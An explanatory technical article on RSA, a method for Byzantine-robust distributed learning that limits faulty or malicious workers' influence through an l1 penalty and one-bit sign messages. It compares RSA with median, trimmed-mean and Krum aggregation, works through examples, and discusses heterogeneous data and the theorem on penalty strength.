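# RSA: limiting the influence of Byzantine workers in distributed learning with an l1 penalty and sign messages

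## Distributed training and the problem of Byzantine workers

RSA, short for Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation, is a method for training one machine-learning model on many computers at once when some of them may send false or corrupted messages. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) designed it for data that differ from one computer to the next, a case that most earlier methods left out. Unlike those methods, which combine the gradients that the computers send, RSA combines their models.

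Developers spread training over many machines partly because datasets and models have outgrown single computers, and partly because much data sits on devices whose owners do not want to hand it over. Federated learning, which Google researchers proposed, addresses the privacy concern by having phones and other devices keep their data, compute on it locally and send only the results. It also exposes the training to sabotage. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) points out that an outside attacker can reprogram such a device and control it completely. The central operator has no access to the data that would show whether a result is genuine.

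### One round of distributed SGD

A model is a list of d numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's errors on the data. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its d slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each parameter by a small amount, proportional to a step size α, in the direction opposite to its slope. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses an estimate of the gradient from a small random batch of data, which takes less computation but is noisy.

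In the distributed version a central machine, the master, holds the shared model x0, and m workers hold the data. Each round has four steps:

1. The master broadcasts x0 to all workers.
2. Worker i draws a random batch from its own data and computes the gradient gi of its loss at x0.
3. Worker i sends gi back.
4. The master adds up what it has received, adds the gradient of a term f0 of its own, and takes a step:

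new x0 = x0 − α (∇f0(x0) + g1 + g2 + … + gm)

The term f0 is a regularisation term, usually a mild penalty on large parameters that keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. In many papers, the master averages the gradients instead of summing them. The sum is m times the mean, and adjusting the step size compensates for the difference.

In an example with five workers and one parameter, ignoring f0, four workers send the slopes 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, which add up to 8.3. With α = 0.1, the master lowers its parameter by about 1 only if the fifth worker sends a similar slope, bringing the sum to a little above 10.

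### The Byzantine worker

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes a group of generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. Computer scientists have since used the term for any component of a system that may behave arbitrarily. In distributed learning, researchers normally assume that the master is reliable and that only the workers can fail.

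Of the m workers, r are regular, meaning they follow the protocol on their own data. The other q = m − r are Byzantine and may send any vector. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) states the standard assumption in full, which is that Byzantine workers also know the master's rule for combining messages and the vectors that all the other workers send, and that they can act together. Chen and colleagues go further and let the attacker take over a different set of machines in every round. Real faults are unlikely to be this bad, but the model is pessimistic so that a guarantee against it also covers crashed processes, faulty memory, damaged data and garbled transmissions, without anyone having to list them.

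Checking a worker's messages directly is impractical because the master would have to repeat the worker's computation on that worker's data. This would defeat the purpose of distributing the work and, in federated learning, of keeping the data with the workers.

Li and colleagues give two attacks by which a single Byzantine worker can corrupt the sum. In the first, the worker sends an enormous vector. If the fifth worker in the example sends 1000, the sum is 1008.3 and the parameter jumps by about 100 in one round, far past any sensible value. In the second, the worker sends the negative of the other workers' total, here −8.3. The sum is then zero, and the model does not change in any round in which the worker does this.

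Both are cases of a more general result. Blanchard and colleagues prove that an attacker can make the master's total equal any vector U by sending U minus the sum of the other messages. The fifth worker can make the master climb the loss as fast as it would otherwise have descended by sending −16.6, which changes the total from 8.3 to −8.3. Fixed non-zero weights on the workers do not prevent this, because the attacker can subtract the weighted sum of the other messages from U and divide the result by its own weight. Averaging over a random subset of the workers does not prevent it either, at least in the model of Chen and colleagues, where the attacker also sees the master's random choices.

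### Robust rules for combining gradients

The usual fix keeps the four steps of the round but replaces the sum, or mean, with a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme messages. The best-known rules date from 2017 and 2018.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the m values received for each of the d parameters. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

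If each message is a point in d-dimensional space, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary mean instead. In the method of Chen and colleagues, the master divides the gradients into batches, averages each batch, and then takes the geometric median of those averages. The geometric median generally has no exact formula, so the master has to approximate it iteratively.

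Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, picks one of the messages and uses it unchanged. For every message, the master sums the squared distances to its m − q − 2 nearest neighbours, and it chooses the message with the smallest sum. The master counts only the nearest neighbours because two attackers could cooperate if it counted all the messages. One would send a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole group away, and the other would send that displaced centre and be chosen. Krum requires a value for q in advance, and its proof requires 2q + 2 < m.

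Applied to the five slopes of the example, the rules give these results (with one parameter the geometric median is the same as the median):

| Rule | Fifth worker sends 1000 | Fifth worker sends −8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 201.66 | 0 |
| Median | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 2.17 | 1.97 |
| Krum | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The mean of the four regular slopes is 2.075, and every robust rule gives a result close to it under both attacks because the regular slopes are close together. To influence the median or survive the trimming, an attacker has to send a value near the regular slopes, which does little damage.

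The proofs assume this closeness. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the regular gradients are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and their guarantee for Krum holds only while the spread of that distribution is small enough relative to the length of the gradient. Chen and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues, assume that all the data points in the system are independent samples from a single source, so the regular workers differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks as the samples grow. Yin and colleagues show that if each worker holds n data points, no method can bring the error on strongly convex problems (defined below) under the order of (1/√n)(q/m + 1/√m), and that the trimmed mean reaches this order. For a fixed share of Byzantine workers, its error therefore still goes to zero as n grows.

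### Why heterogeneous data break the assumption

Data are heterogeneous when their distribution differs from worker to worker. Data on phones are one example, since each phone records one person's photographs, messages and habits. Li and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They split twenty workers into ten pairs and gave each pair the images of a different digit.

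The effect of this on a robust rule is easy to compute for softmax regression, the simple classifier they trained. The classifier gives each digit a score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels, and converts the ten scores into probabilities. If a pixel is inked in every seven and blank in all the other digits, training should raise the weight that links this pixel to the score for "seven". Before training, all weights are zero and each digit has probability 0.1. The slope of the loss in this weight is therefore 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the two workers with sevens. For the other eighteen it is zero, because the pixel is blank in all their images. The sum is −1.8, so plain SGD raises the weight. The median of the twenty values is zero, and so is the trimmed mean if the master trims at least two values at each end. With either rule, the model never learns from this pixel, although all twenty workers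 are honest.

The two workers that hold the sevens look like a pair of attackers because they are a small minority whose messages lie far from the other workers'. A rule that discards such minorities would remove the only workers with images of sevens.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an even smaller example. An odd number of workers each hold +1 or −1, split as evenly as possible. The mean is close to zero, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return either +1 or −1. The same problem appeared in training on an imbalanced split of MNIST with no attackers, where the three rules reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, compared with almost 99 per cent for the plain mean. Larger batches do not fix this, because they average out only the noise within each worker. The gap between a worker with sevens and a worker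 with threes comes from their data and remains at any batch size.

### What a method can reasonably aim for

Before asking how to combine conflicting messages, one has to decide what the right answer would be. Write fi(x) for the expected loss of model x on the data of worker i. Without Byzantine workers the aim would be to minimise the sum of all m losses plus f0. With them this is hopeless, as Li and colleagues observe, since a Byzantine worker can always keep the master from learning anything about its data. They settle for the model x* that minimises

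f0(x) + the sum of fi(x) over the regular workers i.

Later work has mostly kept this target, often averaging the regular losses instead of summing them and omitting a separate f0. If both workers that hold sevens are Byzantine, the target includes no sevens, so even a method that minimizes it exactly produces a model that cannot read them.

The master cannot compute x* directly because it cannot tell which workers are regular. On heterogeneous data, no rule can entirely remove the resulting error. For example, two workers that send unusual messages could be honest and hold rare data, or they could be attackers that made their data up. The correct model differs between these cases, but if the master receives the same twenty messages in both, it must return the same model and will be wrong in at least one.

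Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) quantify this error in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, using a general test for robust rules from the earlier literature. A rule passes with constant κ if the squared distance between its output and the mean of the regular messages is at most κ times the average squared distance of the regular messages from that mean. No rule can have κ below q/(m − 2q). For twenty workers, this limit is 1/3 with four Byzantine workers and 2 with eight, so the best possible guarantee worsens quickly as q approaches half of m. Let G² bound the average squared distance between the regular workers' true gradients and their mean, so that G measures heterogeneity. Ruan and colleagues show that robust SGD has an error floor that remains however long training runs. One part of the floor grows with κG², and another comes from the noise in the batches. Local momentum, in which each worker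 sends a running average of its gradients, removes the noise part but not the part due to heterogeneity. They also prove matching lower bounds, so a sharper analysis would not remove the heterogeneity part. More data per worker does not reduce it either, although more data does reduce the error in the setting of Yin and colleagues.

This leaves room for improvement above the floor, and researchers have tried several approaches. Karimireddy and colleagues keep the old rules but first shuffle the messages into small random groups and average within each, a step they call bucketing. The group averages resemble each other more than the individual messages do, but one Byzantine message contaminates its whole group. If twenty workers are grouped in pairs, four attackers can contaminate four of the ten groups. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators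 under Label Poisoning Attacks*, question the threat model instead. If the bad workers only mislabel their data and otherwise follow the protocol, the harm each can do is limited, and on sufficiently heterogeneous data the plain mean then has a better error bound than the robust rules. Research on the 2017 rules also continues. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that practitioners often prefer to the original, is robust.

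Unlike all of these, RSA changes what the workers send. *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compares twelve earlier methods in a table and lists only two, including RSA, as covering heterogeneous data without restriction. The table lists "strongly-convex" as a limitation of both.

### Norms, subgradients and strong convexity

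A norm measures the size of a vector. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the l2 norm is the ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. They can differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, a vector of d ones has l1 norm d, l2 norm √d and l-infinity norm 1.

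The absolute value |u| has slope −1 for negative u and +1 for positive u, but no single slope at u = 0, where its graph has a corner. A subgradient, which exists even at the corner, is the slope of any line that touches the graph at a given point and never rises above it. At u = 0, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Everywhere else, the subgradient of |u| is the sign of u. For the l1 norm, the vector of the signs of the coordinates is a subgradient.

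Signs also explain why the median resists large values. The median minimises the sum of the absolute distances to the values received, and the slope of that sum at a point y is the number of values below y minus the number above it. The median of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 1000 is 2.1, because two values lie on each side of it, and it stays 2.1 if 1000 is replaced by 3. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Each value contributes to the slope of that sum in proportion to its distance from y, so 1000 outweighs the other four values.

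A function h is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if, for all points x and y,

h(y) ≥ h(x) + ⟨∇h(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product and ‖·‖ for the l2 norm. In words, the graph lies above each of its tangent planes by at least a fixed quadratic bowl. Such a function has exactly one minimiser, and its gradient cannot be small far away from it. The simplest example is (μ/2)‖x‖² itself, and adding this term to any convex loss makes the loss strongly convex. In their analysis Li and colleagues require the property of f0 and of every worker's loss fi. Karimireddy and colleagues count this against RSA as a method that works only for strongly convex objectives, a class to which the training losses of neural networks do not in general belong.

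## The l1 penalty, the update it gives, and the limit on each worker's influence

RSA starts from the target set out above, the model x* that minimises f0(x) plus the regular workers' losses fi(x). All these losses share a single x, so the workers can only report gradients at that point, and those gradients differ when the data are heterogeneous. Li and colleagues rewrite the problem so that the workers report something regular workers should agree on, whatever data they hold.

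### From one shared model to a penalised problem

They begin by giving every regular worker i its own copy of the parameters, the local model xi, while the master keeps x0. The problem becomes

minimise f0(x0) + the sum of fi(xi) over the regular workers i, subject to xi = x0 for every regular worker i.

The solution is the same as before, because the constraint forces all r + 1 copies to equal x*. The benefit is that workers can now send their models instead of their gradients. Zhu and Ling (2022), who later extended RSA in *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, explain that regular workers with different data have different gradients, but their models should end up the same.

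An exact constraint would not survive an attack. The master cannot tell which workers are regular, so it would have to match every model it received, and a single false model would make that impossible. Li and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a price for disagreement:

minimise f0(x0) + the sum over the regular workers i of [ fi(xi) + λ‖xi − x0‖₁ ].

The last term, the l1 penalty, adds λ to the objective for each unit by which a coordinate of worker i's xi differs from the same coordinate of x0. The workers train almost independently when λ is small and stay close to the master when it is large. When λ is at least the consensus threshold λ0, the penalised problem has exactly the same solution as the original one.

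The idea of using such a penalty against unreliable machines predates RSA. In *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (preprint 2013, journal article 2016), Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz studied a network without a master, in which each agent holds a number and exchanges it with its neighbours. Their penalty is λ times the total variation, which is the sum of |x(v) − x(w)| over all linked pairs of agents v and w. Total variation comes from image processing, where penalising it smooths out noise. Full agreement in the network corresponds to an image of one uniform grey. RSA's penalty is the total variation of a star-shaped network, with the master at the centre linked to each worker.

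Ben-Ameur and colleagues also explain that the strict consensus constraint has to be replaced with a penalty so that regular agents can disagree with irregular ones. They used exact gradients of the agents' loss functions. Li and colleagues applied the penalty to training on random batches, and they cite a 2018 paper by Xu, Li and Ling that applies it to loss functions that change over time.

### The two updates

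The penalised objective has corners wherever a coordinate of xi equals the same coordinate of x0, so Li and colleagues use stochastic subgradient steps instead of ordinary gradient descent. In each coordinate, λ|xi − x0| has slope λ sign(xi − x0) with respect to xi and λ sign(x0 − xi) with respect to x0. Adding these slopes to those of the losses gives one update for the regular workers and one for the master.

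Regular worker i: new xi = xi − α ( gi + λ sign(xi − x0) )

Master: new x0 = x0 − α ( ∇f0(x0) + λ [ sign(x0 − x1) + … + sign(x0 − xm) ] )

The sign function acts on each coordinate separately. Worker i computes the gradient gi from a random batch of its data, as in distributed SGD, but it does so at its own model xi and never sends the gradient. The master sums over all m workers because it does not know which ones are Byzantine. For a Byzantine worker, xi stands for whatever vector it has sent.

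Suppose there are five workers and one parameter, with x0 = 3, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, and ignore f0. The four regular workers hold the values 2.6, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.2. Three of these are below x0 and one is above, so the signs of x0 minus each value add up to 3 − 1 = 2. Without the fifth worker, the master would lower x0 by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, to 2.9. If the fifth worker sends 1000, the sum drops to 1 and x0 moves to 2.95. If it sends −1000, the sum rises to 3 and x0 moves to 2.85. No message from the fifth worker can move x0 outside the range from 2.85 to 2.95.

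In a worker's update, the penalty pulls the local model towards the master's model x0, which can oppose the update from the worker's own data. Suppose the worker at 2.6 has a slope of 0.3. Its loss alone would move it down to 2.57, but the penalty pulls it up towards x0 with strength 0.5, so it moves to 2.62 instead. With a slope of 0.8, the worker would move away from the master, to 2.57, despite the penalty. A local model moves away from x0 in a coordinate only while its loss pushes it in that direction with a slope larger than λ in size.

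Adding up all the updates shows why RSA does not discard a minority of regular workers with unusual data. The penalty pulls xi towards x0 as strongly as it pulls x0 towards xi, so the pulls cancel in the sum. Without Byzantine workers, the sum x0 + x1 + … + xr therefore changes in each round by −α times the sum of ∇f0(x0) and all the workers' gradients, as the shared model does in plain SGD.

In the example of the pixel that appears only in sevens, the two workers with sevens contribute their slopes of −0.9 in full, although the other eighteen slopes are zero. If the penalty is strong enough to hold the copies together, they all move in the direction that fits the sevens. They move more slowly than the model in plain SGD would with the same α, because r + 1 copies share the change. Ben-Ameur and colleagues prove a similar property for their network. When the agents are finding the average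 of their starting values, the average over the network stays constant.

### The full round and its messages

Before training, the master chooses a starting value for x0 and each worker one for its local model. All of them use the same λ and the same schedule for α. Each round then has four steps:

1. The master broadcasts x0 to all workers.
2. Each regular worker i sends a message about its current local model. In the 2019 conference version of RSA the message is xi itself, and in the version of Zhu and Ling it is the sign message sign(x0 − xi). A Byzantine worker sends anything it likes.
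3. Each regular worker draws a batch, computes gi at xi and updates xi.
4. The master adds up the signs, which it first has to compute if the workers sent whole models, and updates x0.

The workers and the master both compute their updates using the models from the start of the round, so the updates can run at the same time. When training ends, x0 is the result. An RSA worker has to store its local model between rounds, whereas a worker in distributed SGD needs only its data and the latest broadcast.

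Workers upload much less data if they compute the signs themselves instead of sending their local models to the master. The master's update stays the same, because it adds up the same d signs per worker either way. A local model consists of d numbers, usually of 32 bits each, while a sign message takes d bits. Zhu and Ling trained an image classifier with about 368,000 parameters, for which a whole model takes up about 1.5 MB and a sign message about 46 KB. The master still broadcasts its full model, so the traffic per worker and round, upload and download combined, falls only from about 2.9 MB to 1.5 MB.

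When workers send only signs, the protection depends on the master reading each entry as a single bit. If the message format allowed other numbers, a Byzantine worker could send 1000 instead of a sign, and the master would have to take the sign of each entry before adding it. Signs reveal less about a worker than its whole model does, but they still depend on its private data, so Zhu and Ling also let the workers randomise them.

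### Ties and oscillation

The updates do not specify the value of sign(0), which is needed when a coordinate of xi equals the same coordinate of x0. Li and colleagues allow any value from −1 to 1, since all of these are subgradients of the absolute value at zero. Their proofs rely on this range of values because a worker's own gradient is usually not zero at consensus, and the penalty has to balance it.

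A one-bit message cannot carry a value between −1 and 1, so Zhu and Ling set sign(0) = 1. Under this convention, the two pulls no longer cancel at a tie, because the worker and the master both move down. If all models start out equal, the first round lowers every coordinate of x0 by αλm, whatever the data. When they train the image classifier with 20 workers, α = 0.01 and λ = 0.002, this drop is 0.0004. Exact ties are uncommon once batch noise has separated the models, so the convention then matters little.

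A more lasting effect of messages that can only be +1 or −1 is that the models can oscillate around consensus. The messages do not shrink as the models approach each other, so the master keeps taking steps of the same size and overshoots. Suppose five regular workers all hold 2.00, the master holds 2.01, all slopes are zero and αλ = 0.05. All five signs are +1, so the master drops by 0.25 to 1.76, while each worker moves up to 2.05. In the next round all the signs reverse, and the master returns to 2.01 and the workers to 2.00. With a constant step size, they would repeat this cycle forever.

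Since the swings are proportional to α, a shrinking step size removes them. Ben-Ameur and colleagues prove that, when all agents are regular, their version of the method converges if the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. Li and colleagues also shrink the step size during training. Zhu and Ling keep it constant and accept a small oscillation. In their image classifier, the signs can move a coordinate of x0 by at most 0.0004 per round.

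### The influence bound

Each worker moves each coordinate of x0 by at most αλ per step, and the q Byzantine workers together move it by at most αλq. Worker i affects coordinate j of the master's update only through the term −αλ sij, where sij is the j-th entry of sign(x0 − xi). This entry lies between −1 and 1 whatever vector xi the worker sends, so the term lies between −αλ and αλ. The sum of q such terms therefore lies between −αλq and αλq.

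The proof assumes nothing about the data, the shape of the losses, what the Byzantine workers know or whether they act together. Li and colleagues write that the Byzantine workers' influence on the update depends only on their number, not on the size of their messages.

Each worker contributes at most αλ to any coordinate of the master's step. A Byzantine worker that sends the wrong sign therefore changes that coordinate by 2αλ compared with a regular worker in its place. It can do this in all d coordinates at once, so the combined contribution of q attackers can reach a Euclidean norm of αλq√d. Softmax regression on MNIST has 7,840 weights (784 pixels times 10 classes), so √d is about 89.

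A similar limit protects the regular workers. An attack affects them only through x0, and the penalty moves each coordinate of a local model by at most αλ per step, even if x0 is badly wrong.

One of the tests by Li and colleagues gives an idea of the size of these pushes. Eight of the twenty workers were Byzantine and sent vectors in which every entry was 100. The penalty weight was λ = 0.07, the step size in round k was α = 0.001/√k, and training ran for 5,000 rounds. The sum of 1/√k over these rounds is about 140. The attackers' direct pushes on any one coordinate therefore add up to at most

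8 × 0.07 × 0.001 × 140 ≈ 0.078.

This figure is calculated from the published settings; Li and colleagues do not report it. The attack reaches the limit because 100 is above every coordinate of x0 throughout the run and all eight workers push upwards in every round. In plain SGD with the same step size, eight gradients with entries of 100 would move each coordinate by 8 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.8 in the first round alone.

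Whether 0.078 is small depends on the pushes of the regular workers, which have the same cap. The twelve regular workers can together push each coordinate by at most about 0.118, so they outweigh the attackers when they all agree. If they split nine to three, their net push is that of six workers, which is smaller than the push of the eight attackers, and the attackers determine the direction of the step, apart from the influence of f0.

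The 0.078 figure also leaves out indirect effects. A displaced x0 changes the signs that the regular workers send later and, through the penalty, the points at which they compute their gradients. The figure is not an upper bound for longer runs either, because the sum of 1/√k grows without limit.

For one simple attack, Ben-Ameur and colleagues bounded the final result as well as the single step. In this attack, stubborn agents repeat the same value forever while the regular agents try to find the average of their own starting values. The usual method is linear gossip, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted mean of its own and its neighbours' values. If every regular agent has a path to a stubborn one, the final values depend only on the stubborn agents, even if there is just one.

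The total-variation penalty prevents this, at least if every stubborn agent is linked to every regular agent and all stubborn agents repeat the same value. If λ is large enough for the regular agents to agree among themselves, they settle on a value that differs from their true average by at most λ times the number of stubborn agents. In a simulation with 99 agents, one of them stubborn, λ was 0.05 and the average of the regular agents was 0.1284. When the stubborn agent repeated 10, the others settled 0.05 above their average, and when it repeated −10, they settled 0.05 below. When it repeated 0.16, which is within 0.05 of their average, they adopted that value. Ben-Ameur and colleagues could not find such a formula for general networks. Unlike these stubborn agents, Byzantine workers can also change their message in every round.

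### Squared penalties

Before RSA, Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun (2014), in *Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD*, used the penalty (ρ/2)‖xi − x0‖² to keep local models close to a central one, where ρ corresponds to λ. They wanted to reduce communication and let the workers explore different regions of a loss with many local minima. In their setting, every worker can sample the entire dataset, and there are no attackers.

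The slope of a squared penalty is proportional to the distance, so the master's update becomes

new x0 = x0 + αρ [ (x1 − x0) + … + (xm − x0) ].

This moves x0 part of the way towards the plain mean of the local models, so a single attacker can set the master's model to any value, as in distributed SGD. The table shows the master's new value under each rule for the earlier example, in which x0 = 3 and the regular workers hold 2.6, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.2. Both αλ and αρ are 0.05.

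| Master's rule | Fifth worker sends 2.7 | Fifth worker sends −1000 | Fifth worker sends 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with squared penalty | 2.96 | −47.2 | 52.8 |
| Step with l1 penalty (RSA) | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Jump to the median of the models | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

With the l1 penalty, −1000 has exactly the same effect as the plausible value 2.7.

The penalties also differ when there are no attackers. At the solution of the squared-penalty problem, the slope of worker i's loss equals ρ(x0 − xi). If that slope is not zero, as is normal on heterogeneous data, xi differs from x0 however large ρ is. The l1 penalty has a corner at zero distance, where it can balance any slope up to λ, so it can give full consensus with a finite λ.

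### Medians and majority votes

The l1 penalty is closely related to the coordinate-wise median. If the local models were fixed and f0 were absent, the master's update would be a subgradient step on the sum of the absolute distances |x0 − xi|, which the median minimises. Repeating this update with shrinking step sizes would bring x0 to the median of the local models.

In practice, the master's model takes only one short step per round, and the workers' models move towards it while also fitting the workers' own data. Because RSA compares models rather than gradients, the gradients of a minority, such as the two workers with sevens, accumulate in those workers' local models instead of being lost as they are under the median of gradients.

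*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses signs differently from RSA. All workers compute gradients at one shared model and send only the signs. For each coordinate, the server returns the majority sign, and every worker moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the opposite direction. Messages take one bit per coordinate each way, so signSGD also compresses the download, which RSA does not. The server ignores the size of the majority, while RSA's master takes a longer step when more workers agree.

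The guarantee of Bernstein and colleagues covers any share of adversarial workers below one half, but it assumes adversaries weaker than Byzantine workers. Each adversary may multiply each coordinate of its gradient by a number it chose before seeing that gradient. It can therefore reverse the gradient, rescale it or randomise its signs. The guarantee does not cover attackers that read the other workers' messages and coordinate their own.

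The sign of a gradient can also be misleading without any attack. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a noisy gradient that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is 4.1, so the parameter should decrease, but a worker that follows the sign would increase it nine times out of ten. In their proof for small batches, they exclude such cases by assuming that the noise is symmetric with a single peak.

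*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) shows that signSGD moves according to the sign of the coordinate-wise median of the gradients. It also notes that earlier analyses of signSGD and of SGD with the median assumed homogeneous data.

Heterogeneous data can produce the same numbers as the noise in the example of Bernstein and colleagues. Suppose nine regular workers each have the loss ½(x − 1)² and a tenth regular worker has the loss ½(x + 50)², so their slopes at x = 0 are −1 and 50. The sum of the losses is smallest at x = −4.1, the mean of the ten workers' own minimisers, but majority voting drives x to 1, the median of those minimisers.

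Without f0 or attackers, RSA's solution moves from the median to the mean as λ grows. The penalised problem puts the master at 1 − λ/9 when λ is below 45.9 and at −4.1 otherwise, so a very small λ gives a result close to a majority vote. Comparing models preserves the minority's influence only if the penalty is also strong, and a stronger penalty raises the limit αλ on each attacker's influence by the same factor.

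### The l2 and l-infinity versions

Li and colleagues define RSA for any lp norm with p ≥ 1. The penalty becomes λ‖xi − x0‖p, and in both updates a subgradient of this norm replaces the vector of signs. To bound the influence of a worker, they use the dual norm. This is the lb norm for which 1/b + 1/p = 1, so b is infinity for p = 1, 2 for p = 2, and 1 for p = infinity. Their rule is that z is a subgradient of ‖x‖p exactly when

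⟨z, x⟩ = ‖x‖p and ‖z‖b ≤ 1.

One direction follows from Hölder's inequality, by which ⟨z, y⟩ is at most ‖z‖b‖y‖p. If z satisfies both conditions, then for every y

‖x‖p + ⟨z, y − x⟩ = ⟨z, y⟩ ≤ ‖z‖b‖y‖p ≤ ‖y‖p,

which is the definition of a subgradient.

For the converse, Li and colleagues take any subgradient z and choose a vector y with the same lp norm as x for which Hölder's inequality is an equality. The definition of a subgradient then gives ⟨z, x⟩ ≥ ‖x‖p‖z‖b. Hölder's inequality gives the opposite inequality, so the two sides are equal. Comparing x with 2x and with 0 shows that ⟨z, x⟩ = ‖x‖p, so ‖z‖b = 1 if x is not zero. At x = 0, a similar comparison gives ‖z‖b ≤ 1.

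For p = 1, the rule limits each entry of the subgradient to the range from −1 to 1, as before. For p = 2, the subgradient is the difference x0 − xi divided by its length, so each worker contributes a vector of length at most 1 in a direction of its choice. If the local models stayed fixed, the master would then move towards their geometric median. For p = infinity, the absolute values of the entries add up to at most 1, and a worker affects only the coordinate in which its model differs most from the master's, or divides its influence among several coordinates if they tie.

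The penalty weights are not comparable across norms, and Li and colleagues chose very different ones. The following table uses their settings for the attack with entries of 100. The last two columns, again calculated from these settings, give the largest push one worker can exert in the first round on the 7,840 weights of the MNIST classifier, first on a single coordinate and then as the length of the whole vector.

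| Norm | Subgradient at (3, −4) | λ | First step size | Push on one coordinate | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (1, −1) | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.0062 |
| l2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.2 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| l-infinity | (0, −1) | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The l1 version allows the longest push overall but spreads it evenly across coordinates. With the l2 penalty, a Byzantine worker can concentrate its whole push on one coordinate by sending a copy of the broadcast x0 with only that coordinate changed. In these settings, that coordinate moves about 17 times as far as the l1 version would allow. In their proofs, Li and colleagues use only the fact that each entry of a subgradient lies between −1 and 1, which bounds the squared length of the attackers' combined subgradients by q²d for every p. For p = 2, the dual-norm rule would give the much smaller bound q².

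Only the l1 version works with one-bit messages. With the l2 penalty, a worker must send either its whole model or the d entries of the scaled difference, which saves no communication compared with sending a gradient.

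## How strong the penalty must be

Li and colleagues prove a theorem on how large λ must be for the regular workers to agree. This matters because a larger λ also strengthens every attacker.

### The consensus threshold

The consensus threshold λ0 is the largest absolute value of any coordinate of ∇fi(x*) across all regular workers i, where ∇fi(x*) is the gradient of worker i's expected loss at the target x*.

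Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues states that if λ ≥ λ0, the penalised problem, which includes only the master and the regular workers, has exactly one solution, in which they all hold x*. The theorem assumes that f0 and every fi are strongly convex and have Lipschitz continuous gradients, meaning that the gradient changes between two points by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

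The proof uses the fact that a point minimises a convex function exactly when zero is a subgradient there. It is therefore enough to find subgradients that balance when all copies equal x*. At that point every difference xi − x0 is zero, so any vector with entries between −1 and 1 is a subgradient of the l1 norm. For worker i, choose

νi = −∇fi(x*) / λ.

Its entries lie between −1 and 1 because no coordinate of ∇fi(x*) is larger than λ0 in size, and λ is at least λ0. Two conditions have to hold:

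Worker i: ∇fi(x*) + λνi = 0

Master: ∇f0(x*) − λ(ν1 + … + νr) = 0

The worker's condition holds by the choice of νi. The master's condition has a minus sign because the penalty pulls the two copies in opposite directions. Substituting the νi into the master's condition gives ∇f0(x*) + ∇f1(x*) + … + ∇fr(x*) = 0, which is true because x* minimises f0 plus the regular workers' losses. The solution is unique because of strong convexity.

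When λ is below λ0, the solution cannot be a consensus. Suppose all copies were equal to some y. Adding the master's and workers' conditions cancels the penalty terms and leaves the condition for the target, so y must be x*. But at x*, some worker has a slope larger than λ in some coordinate, so moving that coordinate of the worker's copy away from the master's would lower the objective.

Ben-Ameur and colleagues prove the corresponding equivalence for networks without a master. Agreement on x* solves their penalised problem exactly when, for every group of agents, the slopes at x* add up to no more than λ times the number of links that leave the group. In RSA's star-shaped network, each worker has only one link, so with one parameter this condition reduces to λ ≥ λ0. More links lower the threshold, which was 0.0130 in their simulation of 99 fully connected agents. With λ = 0.005, the agents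 stopped approaching each other after about 200 iterations and never agreed.

### Why a squared penalty is never exact

Unlike the l1 penalty, a squared penalty leaves the copies slightly different no matter how large its weight ρ is, because it is almost zero when the differences are very small.

Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, describe this contrast for constrained problems in general. Squared penalties recover the constrained solution only as the penalty constant goes to infinity, while absolute-value penalties recover it at a finite constant, which must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier in absolute value. A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the minimum would fall if one relaxed a constraint slightly. RSA has one multiplier for each worker and coordinate, equal in absolute value to the slope of that worker's loss at x*, and λ0 is the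 largest of these absolute values. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls this kind of threshold the "least exact penalty parameter".

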